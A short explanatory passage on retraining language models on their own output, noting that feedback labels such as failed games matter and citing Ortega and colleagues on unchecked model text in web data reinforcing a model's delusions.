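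Training a model on its own output helps only if the data include how the world responded. The padlock model improved because its failed games were labeled "failure". Ortega and colleagues warn that a model's text can end up in the web pages used to retrain it. If nobody has checked that text, the model learns to predict its own guesses as if informed people had written them, which strengthens its delusions.
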